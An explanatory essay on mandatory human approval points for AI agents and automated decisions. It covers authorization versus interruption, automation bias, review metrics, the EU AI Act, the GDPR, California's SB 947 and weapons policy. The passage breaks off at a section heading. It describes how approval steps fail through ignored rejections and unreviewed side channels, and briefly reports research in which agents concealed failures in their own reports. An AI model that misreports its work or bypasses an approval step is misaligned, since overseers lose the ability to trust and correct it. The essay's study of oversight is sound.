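# Keeping mandatory human veto points in AI deployments

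## What a mandatory human veto point is

A mandatory human veto point is a step that an automated process cannot complete without an authorised person's permission. Banks, factories and the custodians of nuclear weapons used such steps long before artificial intelligence. Organisations now also build them around AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, changing records or sending payments. Their purpose is to keep certain decisions with a person, usually expensive or irreversible ones.

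A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads an incoming invoice for €40,000, matches it with the purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account and fills in a payment order. The bank executes the order only after the company's payments officer approves it, and the agent cannot give that approval. If the officer refuses or is away, no payment is made. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide for developers, lists sending money, deleting data and publishing content among the actions for which an agent must wait for explicit approval. The guide requires no approval for searches and calculations. For an intermediate group of actions, such as modifying a file, the agent proceeds, notifies the user and leaves a way to undo the change.

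### Authorization, interruption and later review

The officer's approval is a prior authorization, meaning no payment goes out until someone says yes. The company could instead rely on interruption, where the agent announces each payment and sends it after thirty minutes unless the officer stops it. The officer may have the same screen and information in both cases, but under interruption, an officer who doesn't respond because they are ill, overloaded or in a meeting has in practice approved every payment.

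*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) places the two arrangements next to each other on a scale of nine levels of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its recommendation if and when the human approves. At level six, it allows "a restricted time for human veto prior to automatic execution". Level six is not a veto point in the sense used here, despite the word "veto", because the action goes ahead if the human does nothing. A single setting can turn one level into the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* offers developers three options for when a user does not respond in time: repeat the notification, abort, or proceed with a "safe default". For a supplier payment, the safe default is to keep the money. Engineers say that such a step "fails closed", meaning that it blocks the action when approval is missing, late or unclear.

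Aviation researchers call the two sides of this distinction management by consent and management by exception. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when the task was less critical, which seems sensible, but also when time pressure and workload were high. People are thus inclined to give up authorization when they are least able to catch a machine's mistake in time.

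Requiring authorization causes delay, because everything waits for a person. A supplier can wait a day, but in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an influential paper on industrial automation, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she saw no role for a human decision. She argued that the response has to be automatic and reliable, and that if engineers cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

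Monitoring gives a person less control than either arrangement. Someone watching the agent's payments on a screen may notice a wrong one within seconds, but watching does not hold the payment back. An appeal comes even later, when the supplier complains that no money has arrived and the company tries to recover it from whoever received it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, argued in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight during operation can matter most, because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect.

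Many working systems mix these forms. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents on large language models (LLMs), lists three common patterns: approval before an action, review of the results afterwards, and escalation, in which the agent works alone until a risk signal makes it halt and ask a person. Escalation creates a veto point only for actions that trigger the signal. If the system classifies a forged invoice as routine, the officer never decides on it.

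### Five conditions for a real decision

The officer really decides about the €40,000 only if the payment cannot go ahead without her approval, no other route leads to the same payment, she has information that does not come from the agent and enough time to use it, and she can refuse without penalty. An approval button alone does not guarantee these conditions.

Suppose the officer clicks "Reject", the software records the click, and the payment goes out anyway because a developer never connected the button to the part of the program that instructs the bank. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), an audit of approval steps in agent software, found four publicly available workflows for the automation tool n8n that carried out the protected action after a person had rejected it. It also found the reverse fault, in which 7 of 300 paired approvals remained unfinished. An ignored rejection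 is more dangerous than an unfinished approval. The supplier will tell the company if an approved payment doesn't arrive, but when a rejected payment goes through, everything on the officer's screen looks right.

Without independent information, the officer cannot tell the agent's errors from facts. If a fraudster sends an invoice with a changed account number, the agent may copy the number and report that all details match. To notice the fraud, the officer needs the original invoice and the account number the company already had on file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. Even honest systems are hard to check from the outside. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots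 fly eight descent scenarios, each with a conflict either within the air traffic controller's clearance or in the way the automation implemented it. The pilots could reject the automation's proposals, but they often missed the conflict and let the action proceed, most often when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

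Time pressure made the pilots' performance worse, and office workers can face it too. If 400 payment orders arrive at four o'clock and the bank's deadline is five, a single reviewer has nine seconds for each order. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore includes a maximum workload for each shift and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

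An officer with plenty of time to decide may still approve if refusing would have bad consequences for her. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers were formally allowed to override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In the payment example, a manager who demands a written justification for every refusal but none for an approval would discourage refusals in much the same way. The EDPS wants operators to have the authority to halt an entire system "without risk of reprisal".

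Finally, the approval step may work perfectly but cover only one of several payment channels. If the agent can also pay with a company card that nobody reviews, the payment can still go through after the officer refuses the payment order. This can happen without bad intent, for example when a colleague who wants the supplier paid before the weekend directs the agent to the card.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives a somewhat different list, in which the overseer needs sufficient causal power, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power roughly covers the conditions that the approval is necessary and that there are no side routes, while access to knowledge covers information and, in practice, time. Self-control and intentions depend on the reviewer, and no design of the approval step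 can supply them. An officer who shares the proceeds with a fake supplier can meet all five conditions and still approve the fraud.

### Sign-off, two-person rules, interlocks and licences

The officer's approval in the example is a sign-off, which is one person's recorded approval of one decision or action before it takes effect. A sign-off takes few resources and identifies who is responsible for the decision, but its effectiveness depends entirely on that person.

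A two-person rule, which bankers call dual control, requires approval from two authorized people. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, explains in its *Risk Management Manual of Examination Policies* (2004) for bank examiners that each person's work checks the other's and that nobody should control a transaction alone. For nuclear weapons, the U.S. Air Force's *AFI 91-104* also requires each team member to be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, so a second person who doesn't understand the task would not qualify.

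An interlock is a physical or electronic device that prevents an action until a set condition is met. Factories fit interlocks to machine guards so that a press cannot close while its guard is open. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes a similar device for nuclear weapons, the permissive action link, which blocks arming or firing until someone enters an authorized code. An interlock becomes a human veto point when the condition is a person's approval, for example when the bank's computer rejects any payment order that lacks the officer's digital signature.

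A licence is permission from an authority to operate a system, and the authority can limit, suspend or withdraw it. It applies to the system rather than to individual actions. A regulator could decide whether the company may run payment agents, but it would not need to see any invoices.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Even a well-built veto point can end in rubber-stamping, which is approval without judging the case. One cause is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as over-reliance on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, divides the resulting errors into omission and commission. The officer commits an error of omission if she overlooks a changed account number because the agent did not flag it. She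 commits an error of commission if she follows the agent's recommendation to pay even though the delivery note in front of her shows that the goods never arrived.

The review found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Two officers who look at the same recommendation can therefore make the same mistake, which weakens a two-person rule unless each examines the case separately. Training and instructions did not prevent the bias. This is a problem for the EU AI Act, which relies in part on making overseers aware of the bias, and for the training that the EDPS recommends. Two other items on the EDPS checklist change the task itself and look more promising: having users periodically decide without the system's help, and having more than one person independently oversee a high-stakes decision.

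Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, warns that some decision-makers reject a system's suggestions on principle, and that human intervention can then produce worse results than the system would alone.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests. Even an officer who distrusts the agent may click through the ninetieth payment of the morning. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that users approve by reflex when there are too many prompts, but the agent can do irreversible damage when there are too few. It proposes standing rules, which are decisions made in advance for a whole class of actions. The software always blocks some actions, always allows others, and sends only the rest to a person. *The Hitchhiker's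 Guide to Agentic AI* goes further and suggests that developers consider automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. That advice is risky because a long run of approvals may mean either that the agent is reliable or that nobody has been reading the requests.

### Bainbridge's argument

A more basic difficulty grows as the machine improves. Bainbridge wrote about process plants in which designers had automated normal operation and left the operator to watch, and to take over when something went wrong. Skills decay when people do not use them, and so does knowledge, because retrieving it depends on how often a person needs it. The operator who takes over is therefore out of practice when the task is unusually hard. Watching does not maintain the skills, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep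 effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task". Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

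A payments officer who entered invoices by hand for ten years will probably notice when a supplier that bills quarterly has billed twice in a month, but a successor who has only approved the agent's work may not. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about the plants of her time. Former manual operators were monitoring them with skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

The argument applies only in part. A plant operator who takes over has to steer the process, but the payments officer only has to refuse. When in doubt, she can refuse and accept that the payment will be late, but she still needs to know what a normal invoice looks like. Writing about AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues say that "oversight degrades the overseer" and cite studies of lost skills and reduced vigilance among people who use AI heavily. They describe the evidence as emerging, and much of it concerns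 the use of AI in general rather than the approval of an agent's actions.

### Measuring a veto point

Four measures help distinguish a working veto point from a nominal one. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests a reviewer refuses. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests she refuses. The override rate is the share of all machine recommendations she rejects or changes. Reviewer capacity is the number of requests she can judge properly in a given time.

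Suppose the agent submits 1,000 payment orders, of which 20 are harmful. One officer reads them carefully. Another refuses the same number at random.

| | Careful officer | Random refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders refused, of 20 | 15 | about 1 |
| Harmless orders refused, of 980 | 49 | about 63 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 6.4% |
| False refusals | 5% | 6.4% |
| Override rate | 6.4% | 6.4% |

The override rate cannot distinguish the two. When the reviewer can only approve or refuse, the override rate is *hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*, where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests the reviewer refuses, and *f* is the share of harmless requests the reviewer refuses. When harmful requests are rare, most refusals tend to be of harmless requests. Even for the careful officer, 49 of the 64 refusals were mistakes.

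Companies can calculate the override rate from their logs. The catch rate is harder to measure, because someone has to know which requests were harmful. The EDPS lists both error detection rate and override frequency as possible indicators, and recommends testing operators with artificial anomalies, as long as this does not impair their work or affect the people concerned. That condition matters because operators may stop trusting the system, which is why Bainbridge considered it a mistake to raise the rate of computer failure artificially to keep them alert.

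AI agents strain this arrangement most by preparing orders faster than people can review them. At five minutes per order and six hours of review a day, an officer can judge 72 orders. An agent that prepares one order a minute for eight hours overnight produces 480, enough for almost seven officers. Ten such agents would need 67 officers. Five minutes may also be too little, since the officer may have to examine more than the final order. Mitchell and colleagues describe how an agent's plans, tool choices and intermediate results accumulate faster than a person can meaningfully review them. The company can hire more reviewers, let more payments pass under standing rules, or slow the agents down. Bainbridge concluded in 1983 that if a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even where that is not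 the most efficient way.

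## Laws that require a human decision

The company in the earlier example chose to have an approval step. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its data protection law requires a firm to have an officer approve a payment agent's transfer when it settles another firm's invoice. The law does require human involvement elsewhere, mostly where a machine's output can deprive someone of a job, a loan or their liberty. A few of these provisions create a strict veto point, where nothing happens until a person approves. More often, they only require that a person be able to step in or have some part in the decision, without specifying how large that part must be.

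### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices, and systems for sensitive fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that develops and sells recruitment software is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

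The official text of the human oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, choose not to use the system, and interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

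These are all abilities, and none of them requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. An employer may let recruitment software reject applicants automatically while a trained member of staff watches. In the terms used earlier, the stop button allows interruption but does not require prior authorization. The Article also qualifies the list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider may either build an oversight measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. The "safe state" may be the hardest part to engineer. Recruitment software is easy to halt, but some processes cannot be stopped safely halfway, as Bainbridge pointed out about aircraft.

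One paragraph of Article 14 does create a veto point, a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. This covers, for example, software that compares faces in a camera feed with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Requiring separate verification guards against the shared errors described earlier.

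The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a police force needs legislation to be exempt. Police forces and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, and a false match can do the most harm when they act on it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) describes two cases of misplaced trust. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. The London result suggests that a second officer is a limited safeguard if both officers trust the software too much.

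These requirements do not bind anyone yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI embedded in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

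### Automation bias as a legal term

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names a psychological bias, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU provision that names one, and they found no explanation in the legislative history for why the Act mentions only this bias. They also think the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two, because the Act names the bias only in the provider's obligations. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but many causes of automation bias arise in the deployer's workplace, including workload, fatigue, training and whether anyone holds the overseer to account for the result. For example, a software company that warns an employer's staff about over-reliance cannot stop the employer from giving one person 400 cases a day.

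Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should read this together with Article 14 and accept a duty to counter automation bias as well. That reading is plausible, but the text does not state it explicitly. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their own duty as a notification requirement and add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They argue that this would fall short because Article 14 requires effective oversight. The experiments described earlier support them, since neither training nor instructions prevented the bias.

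If the law penalizes only excessive trust, a cautious provider might design its system to present every output as doubtful, and overseers would then reject correct outputs too. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislator may have accepted these mistaken rejections in order to keep decisions in human hands. They would prefer technical standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the provider's duty covers biases other than excessive trust and changes with the evidence.

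They also identify a gap in Article 6, which decides what counts as high-risk. A provider can conclude from its own assessment that its system falls outside this category, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority checks this conclusion before the product goes on sale. Yet automation bias occurs precisely when a system supports a human decision, and once the provider has classified the system as not high-risk, Article 14 no longer applies.

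### GDPR Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made "solely" by automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organization relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand that a human intervene, state their view, and contest the decision.

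This human intervention comes after the decision, so it is an appeal rather than a veto point. Green objects that people must invoke the right themselves after the decision has harmed them, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

Read literally, the word "solely" would let a bank escape Article 22 by having a clerk click "Confirm" on every automated refusal. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 guidance, which Green quotes, by saying that human oversight of the decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the outcome and must weigh all the relevant information, not only the machine's recommendation. This test is the regulators' interpretation and does not appear in Article 22 itself.

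The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

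If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the lender would have made one without knowing how the score was calculated. The CJEU saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 in this way. It held that a "decision" can include calculating a score, and that the calculation is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

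After this ruling, a bank employee's signature at the end of the process does not exempt the score from Article 22. The court considered what usually happens to people with a low score, even though the lender was formally free to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR if its trained and well-informed overseer accepts the machine's output in nearly every case.

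The ruling may apply less broadly when one company both calculates the score and reviews it. The CJEU's argument about circumvention concerned three parties, where the party making the decision lacked the information. A single company does have it, so the question is again whether the reviewer's involvement is more than token.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Its privacy regulator had already warned, in guidance that Green also quotes, that a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then defined a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Whoever applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Organisations previously needed one of the three exceptions to make significant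 decisions by machine alone. The Act now lets them make most such decisions as long as they inform people about them and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### California's SB 947

California has come closer to requiring human sign-off. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and concerns decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion and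 materially affects people. The employer's duties depend on how much it relied on the system.

| Reliance on the system | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Sole | Sole reliance is forbidden |
| Primary | Have a person corroborate the decision, notify the employee in writing, and describe the employee's data on request |
| Less than primary | No duty to corroborate or notify, but the employer must prove the lesser reliance if an enforcement case turns on it |

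The Act does not define "primarily", so most disputes will probably be about the boundary between the second and third rows. An employer that wants to avoid corroboration has an incentive to describe the system as one input among several. But once a labour official or prosecutor has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must demonstrate either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

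Corroboration means that the employer directs a person to check the decision against the data behind the system's output or against "other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The Act's examples are supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision. The output also stays unusable if nobody finishes the review, so in this respect the step fails closed. The employer can still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

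The Act's weak point is the word "or", which appears to let a reviewer rely on a single source. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner was idle for forty minutes. The reviewer can corroborate the recommendation by finding the idle minutes in the scanner log. If the worker spent that time helping an injured colleague, the log will not show it. A conscientious reviewer would ask her supervisor, but the Act does not appear to require this. The Act therefore does not guarantee information that is independent of the machine, which is one of the conditions for a real decision. It also sets no standard for the reviewer's training, time or authority, and does not prevent the employer from choosing the manager who wanted the dismissal as the reviewer.

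Even so, the Act requires more than an option to override. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a commentary on the law, compares it with Amazon's practice at a warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its productivity system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that the system dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override it. The site had about 2,500 full-time staff, of whom Amazon dismissed roughly 300 for inefficiency in a little over a year. According to the commentary, the supervisors' power to override is close to what SB 947 now demands. But an override option lets a dismissal go ahead if the supervisor does nothing, whereas SB 947 does not allow it to rest on the system's output until somebody has corroborated that output.

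The financial penalty is small, at $500 per violation. If an employer dismissed 300 people without corroboration and each case counted as one violation, it would owe $150,000. A court can add punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction, which might worry a large company more. Only public authorities can bring such a case, and workers have no right to sue under the Act, according to the bill author's press release, the California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). The Act exempts systems that an employer needs to comply with certain federal aviation and defence requirements. A collective agreement can also waive the Act if the agreement provides other protection from algorithmic management.

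Earlier versions were stricter. One required written notice whenever a system had assisted in a decision, and one let workers sue. Several covered "deactivation", the term online platforms use for removing a worker's account, and gave workers a copy of twelve months of their data instead of a description. The legislature removed these provisions, but the clause that puts the burden of proof on the employer still refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and not to a termination. An employer that dismisses someone may well argue that the clause doesn't apply.

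A predecessor, SB 7, would also have covered hiring and promotion. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools, HR Dive reported. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the narrower SB 947, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

Governments have made their strongest statements about human control where the stakes are highest, in the use of nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use these weapons. Their statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It does not define control, and neither country can inspect the other's systems to verify it. A president with a few minutes to act on a computer's warning of an attack could hardly check the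 warning, but the statement would still count him as being in control.

In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on the use of nuclear weapons. Such a requirement is a true veto point, because a launch does not happen if the people responsible for it do nothing. However, the provision is a declaration of policy, and it does not rule out AI in the warning and planning systems that inform the president.

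For other weapons, US policy under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers of these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment when launching the weapon, long before it finds a target. The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, which is closer to issuing a permit for a whole system than to approving a single action. Exceptions include certain supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attack.

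Critics of autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control". The phrase has wide support, but Green notes that it is so imprecise that people don't agree on what it entails. People who want a human to approve every target can endorse it, and so can people who would accept just a careful human decision to launch the weapon.

### What enforcement would have to prove

A statute can require a company to have a human reviewer, but it can't guarantee that the reviewer exercises judgment, and proving that she merely followed the machine is difficult even with full access to the files. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this problem for Article 14. An overseer who approves a wrong output may have trusted the system too much, but she may also have had bad data or made a reasonable mistake, and one case isn't enough to tell which. Researchers establish automation bias through experiments with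 many decisions, and re-enacting an office's work for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would examine the conditions of the review. For example, time stamps could show whether an overseer had paused long enough to read what she approved.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right answer was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other research, ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the software selects three women and four men for interview. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and a court might agree with her, because EU discrimination law relies less on fixed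 thresholds than on context. The provider, the employer and the court could therefore each calculate a different catch rate for the same overseer.

SB 947 avoids part of the difficulty by making the employer prove compliance, but it creates another. The employer must tell the employee in writing that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and this statement will be the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the case or ten seconds. To tell such reviews apart, an investigator would need records of how reviewers worked and how often they refused. Neither SB 947 nor Article 14 applies yet, so there is nothing to investigate under either. Article 22 has applied since 2018, but in the SCHUFA case the CJEU relied on the referring court's findings about how lenders behaved and did not examine any bank's review process.

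### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green doubts that better wording would solve the problem. He collected 41 documents that prescribe or discuss human oversight of algorithms in government: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that a person keeps discretion over the final decision. The remaining seven state that human involvement can be superficial and require it to be "meaningful".

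Green argues that none of the three approaches has empirical support. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by adding a nominal reviewer, and irrelevant to the many government systems in which a person already makes the final decision. The SCHUFA ruling, which came a year after his article, has made avoidance harder in the EU. Discretion to override an algorithm can make matters worse. American judges regularly override risk assessments, frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green found no document that precisely defined meaningful oversight, and the measures that policymakers recommend for it can backfire. In some studies, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust the output more even when it was wrong.

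The evidence is mixed. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. Most of his evidence concerns people who have to combine a prediction about a defendant or a family with other considerations, which is harder than checking whether an invoice matches a delivery note.

His second objection is that oversight rules legitimize faulty tools. A tool that makes too many errors to work unsupervised is still unfit for use if its supervisors cannot reliably find those errors. The rules permit it anyway because a supervisor exists, and public concern subsides. Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in such tools but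 allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so if it may not change any, there is no reason to show it to a judge.

The argument depends on how bad the supervisors are. A reviewer who catches three quarters of the harmful outputs, like the careful officer in the earlier calculation, may make a mediocre tool acceptable for some purposes. The argument also depends on what would have happened without the rule. Green shows that courts and agencies cited human oversight when they defended controversial tools, but his survey of policy documents could not show that they would otherwise have given the tools up.

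### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of the human operator in a highly automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted in SmarterArticles).

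The wrongful arrest in Detroit followed a similar pattern. According to Green, representatives of all three technology companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The detective was careless, but Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers because they had decided to use such a system.

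In law, SB 947 avoids this outcome by placing both the duties and the penalty on the employer. A reviewer who wrongly corroborates a dismissal has not broken the Act, and an employer that broke the rules cannot escape liability by blaming her. But if the employer followed the rules and the dismissal was still unjust, the file will name the reviewer who confirmed it, and the company that sold the software has no duties under the Act. The employer is then likely to discipline the reviewer and keep the system.

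A reviewer who refuses to corroborate a dismissal also has little protection. The Act forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it, file a complaint or help to enforce it. A reviewer who declines to corroborate twenty dismissals in a month might argue that she was helping to enforce the Act, but the provision seems to be written for the workers whom the system evaluates. If a court read it that way, she could lose her job for doing the review properly.

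Green's criticism that such laws legitimize flawed systems applies more directly to SB 947. The Act does not require employers to test whether their systems are accurate or whether reviewers notice errors, so an employer can buy a poor system, assign a reviewer and use the scores. But before the Act, California employers could already use such scores without any reviewer, and they will now have to discard those that nobody can corroborate. Whether the Act restrains employers or merely legitimizes poor systems depends on how often reviewers reject the scores.

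### Approval before adoption

Green would move the main decision earlier, to before a government agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to justify its plan in writing and get approval. The justification would first address whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some applications outright, including facial recognition by police, because greater accuracy would not remove his objections to them. For the rest, the agency would weigh how much discretion the decision requires against how trustworthy the algorithm is. It could rely mostly on the algorithm if the decision requires little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, but people should decide without the algorithm if it is unreliable and the decision requires much discretion.

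If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must show by experiment that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, then with the professionals who will use the system, and monitoring them after it goes live. The agency then publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

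SB 947 has no such requirement, although its definition of an employer includes state agencies, cities and school districts. A city could introduce a system that scores its bus drivers for dismissal without showing that the scores are accurate or that its reviewers can tell good scores from bad. Green's proposal would require the city to produce that evidence first, and the officials who signed the report would find it harder to blame a reviewer later. Private employers have no council or electorate to approve their software, so a regulator would have to approve it, which would resemble licensing.

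The proposal is also easier to scale, because reviewing a system once takes the same effort whether it makes a hundred decisions a year or a million, while an individual reviewer's work grows with every case. But a council can approve a report as carelessly as a clerk approves a refusal, particularly if the report is long and technical and the vendor supplied most of it. Green demands evidence that human oversight works before anyone relies on it. He offers precedents for public approval, but no comparable evidence that it reduces harmful decisions, and he concedes that getting the public to take part is still an open challenge. He does not propose to leave the algorithms unsupervised. Even a well-tested system will sometimes recommend dismissing the wrong person, and the council that approved the system will not review individual cases.

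## Licences and staged permits

A licence resembles the one-time approval that Green proposes, except that the authority can attach conditions to it and revoke it. A regulator licensing the payment agent from the earlier example would examine the software, its error record and the company's plans for supervising it. The regulator could limit the agent to payments below €5,000, ask for monthly figures and shut the agent down if the figures were bad.

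The regulator's approval is a veto point because the agent may not run without it. But the regulator judges the system's overall performance, and an agent that pays 99 out of 100 invoices correctly can still send the other payment to a fraudster. Unless the licence also requires human sign-off on individual payments, no person decides whether to make that one. A staged permit tries to combine licensing with sign-off. People approve every action at first, and the regulator drops this requirement once the results are good enough.

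### Licensing a system, a person or a supply

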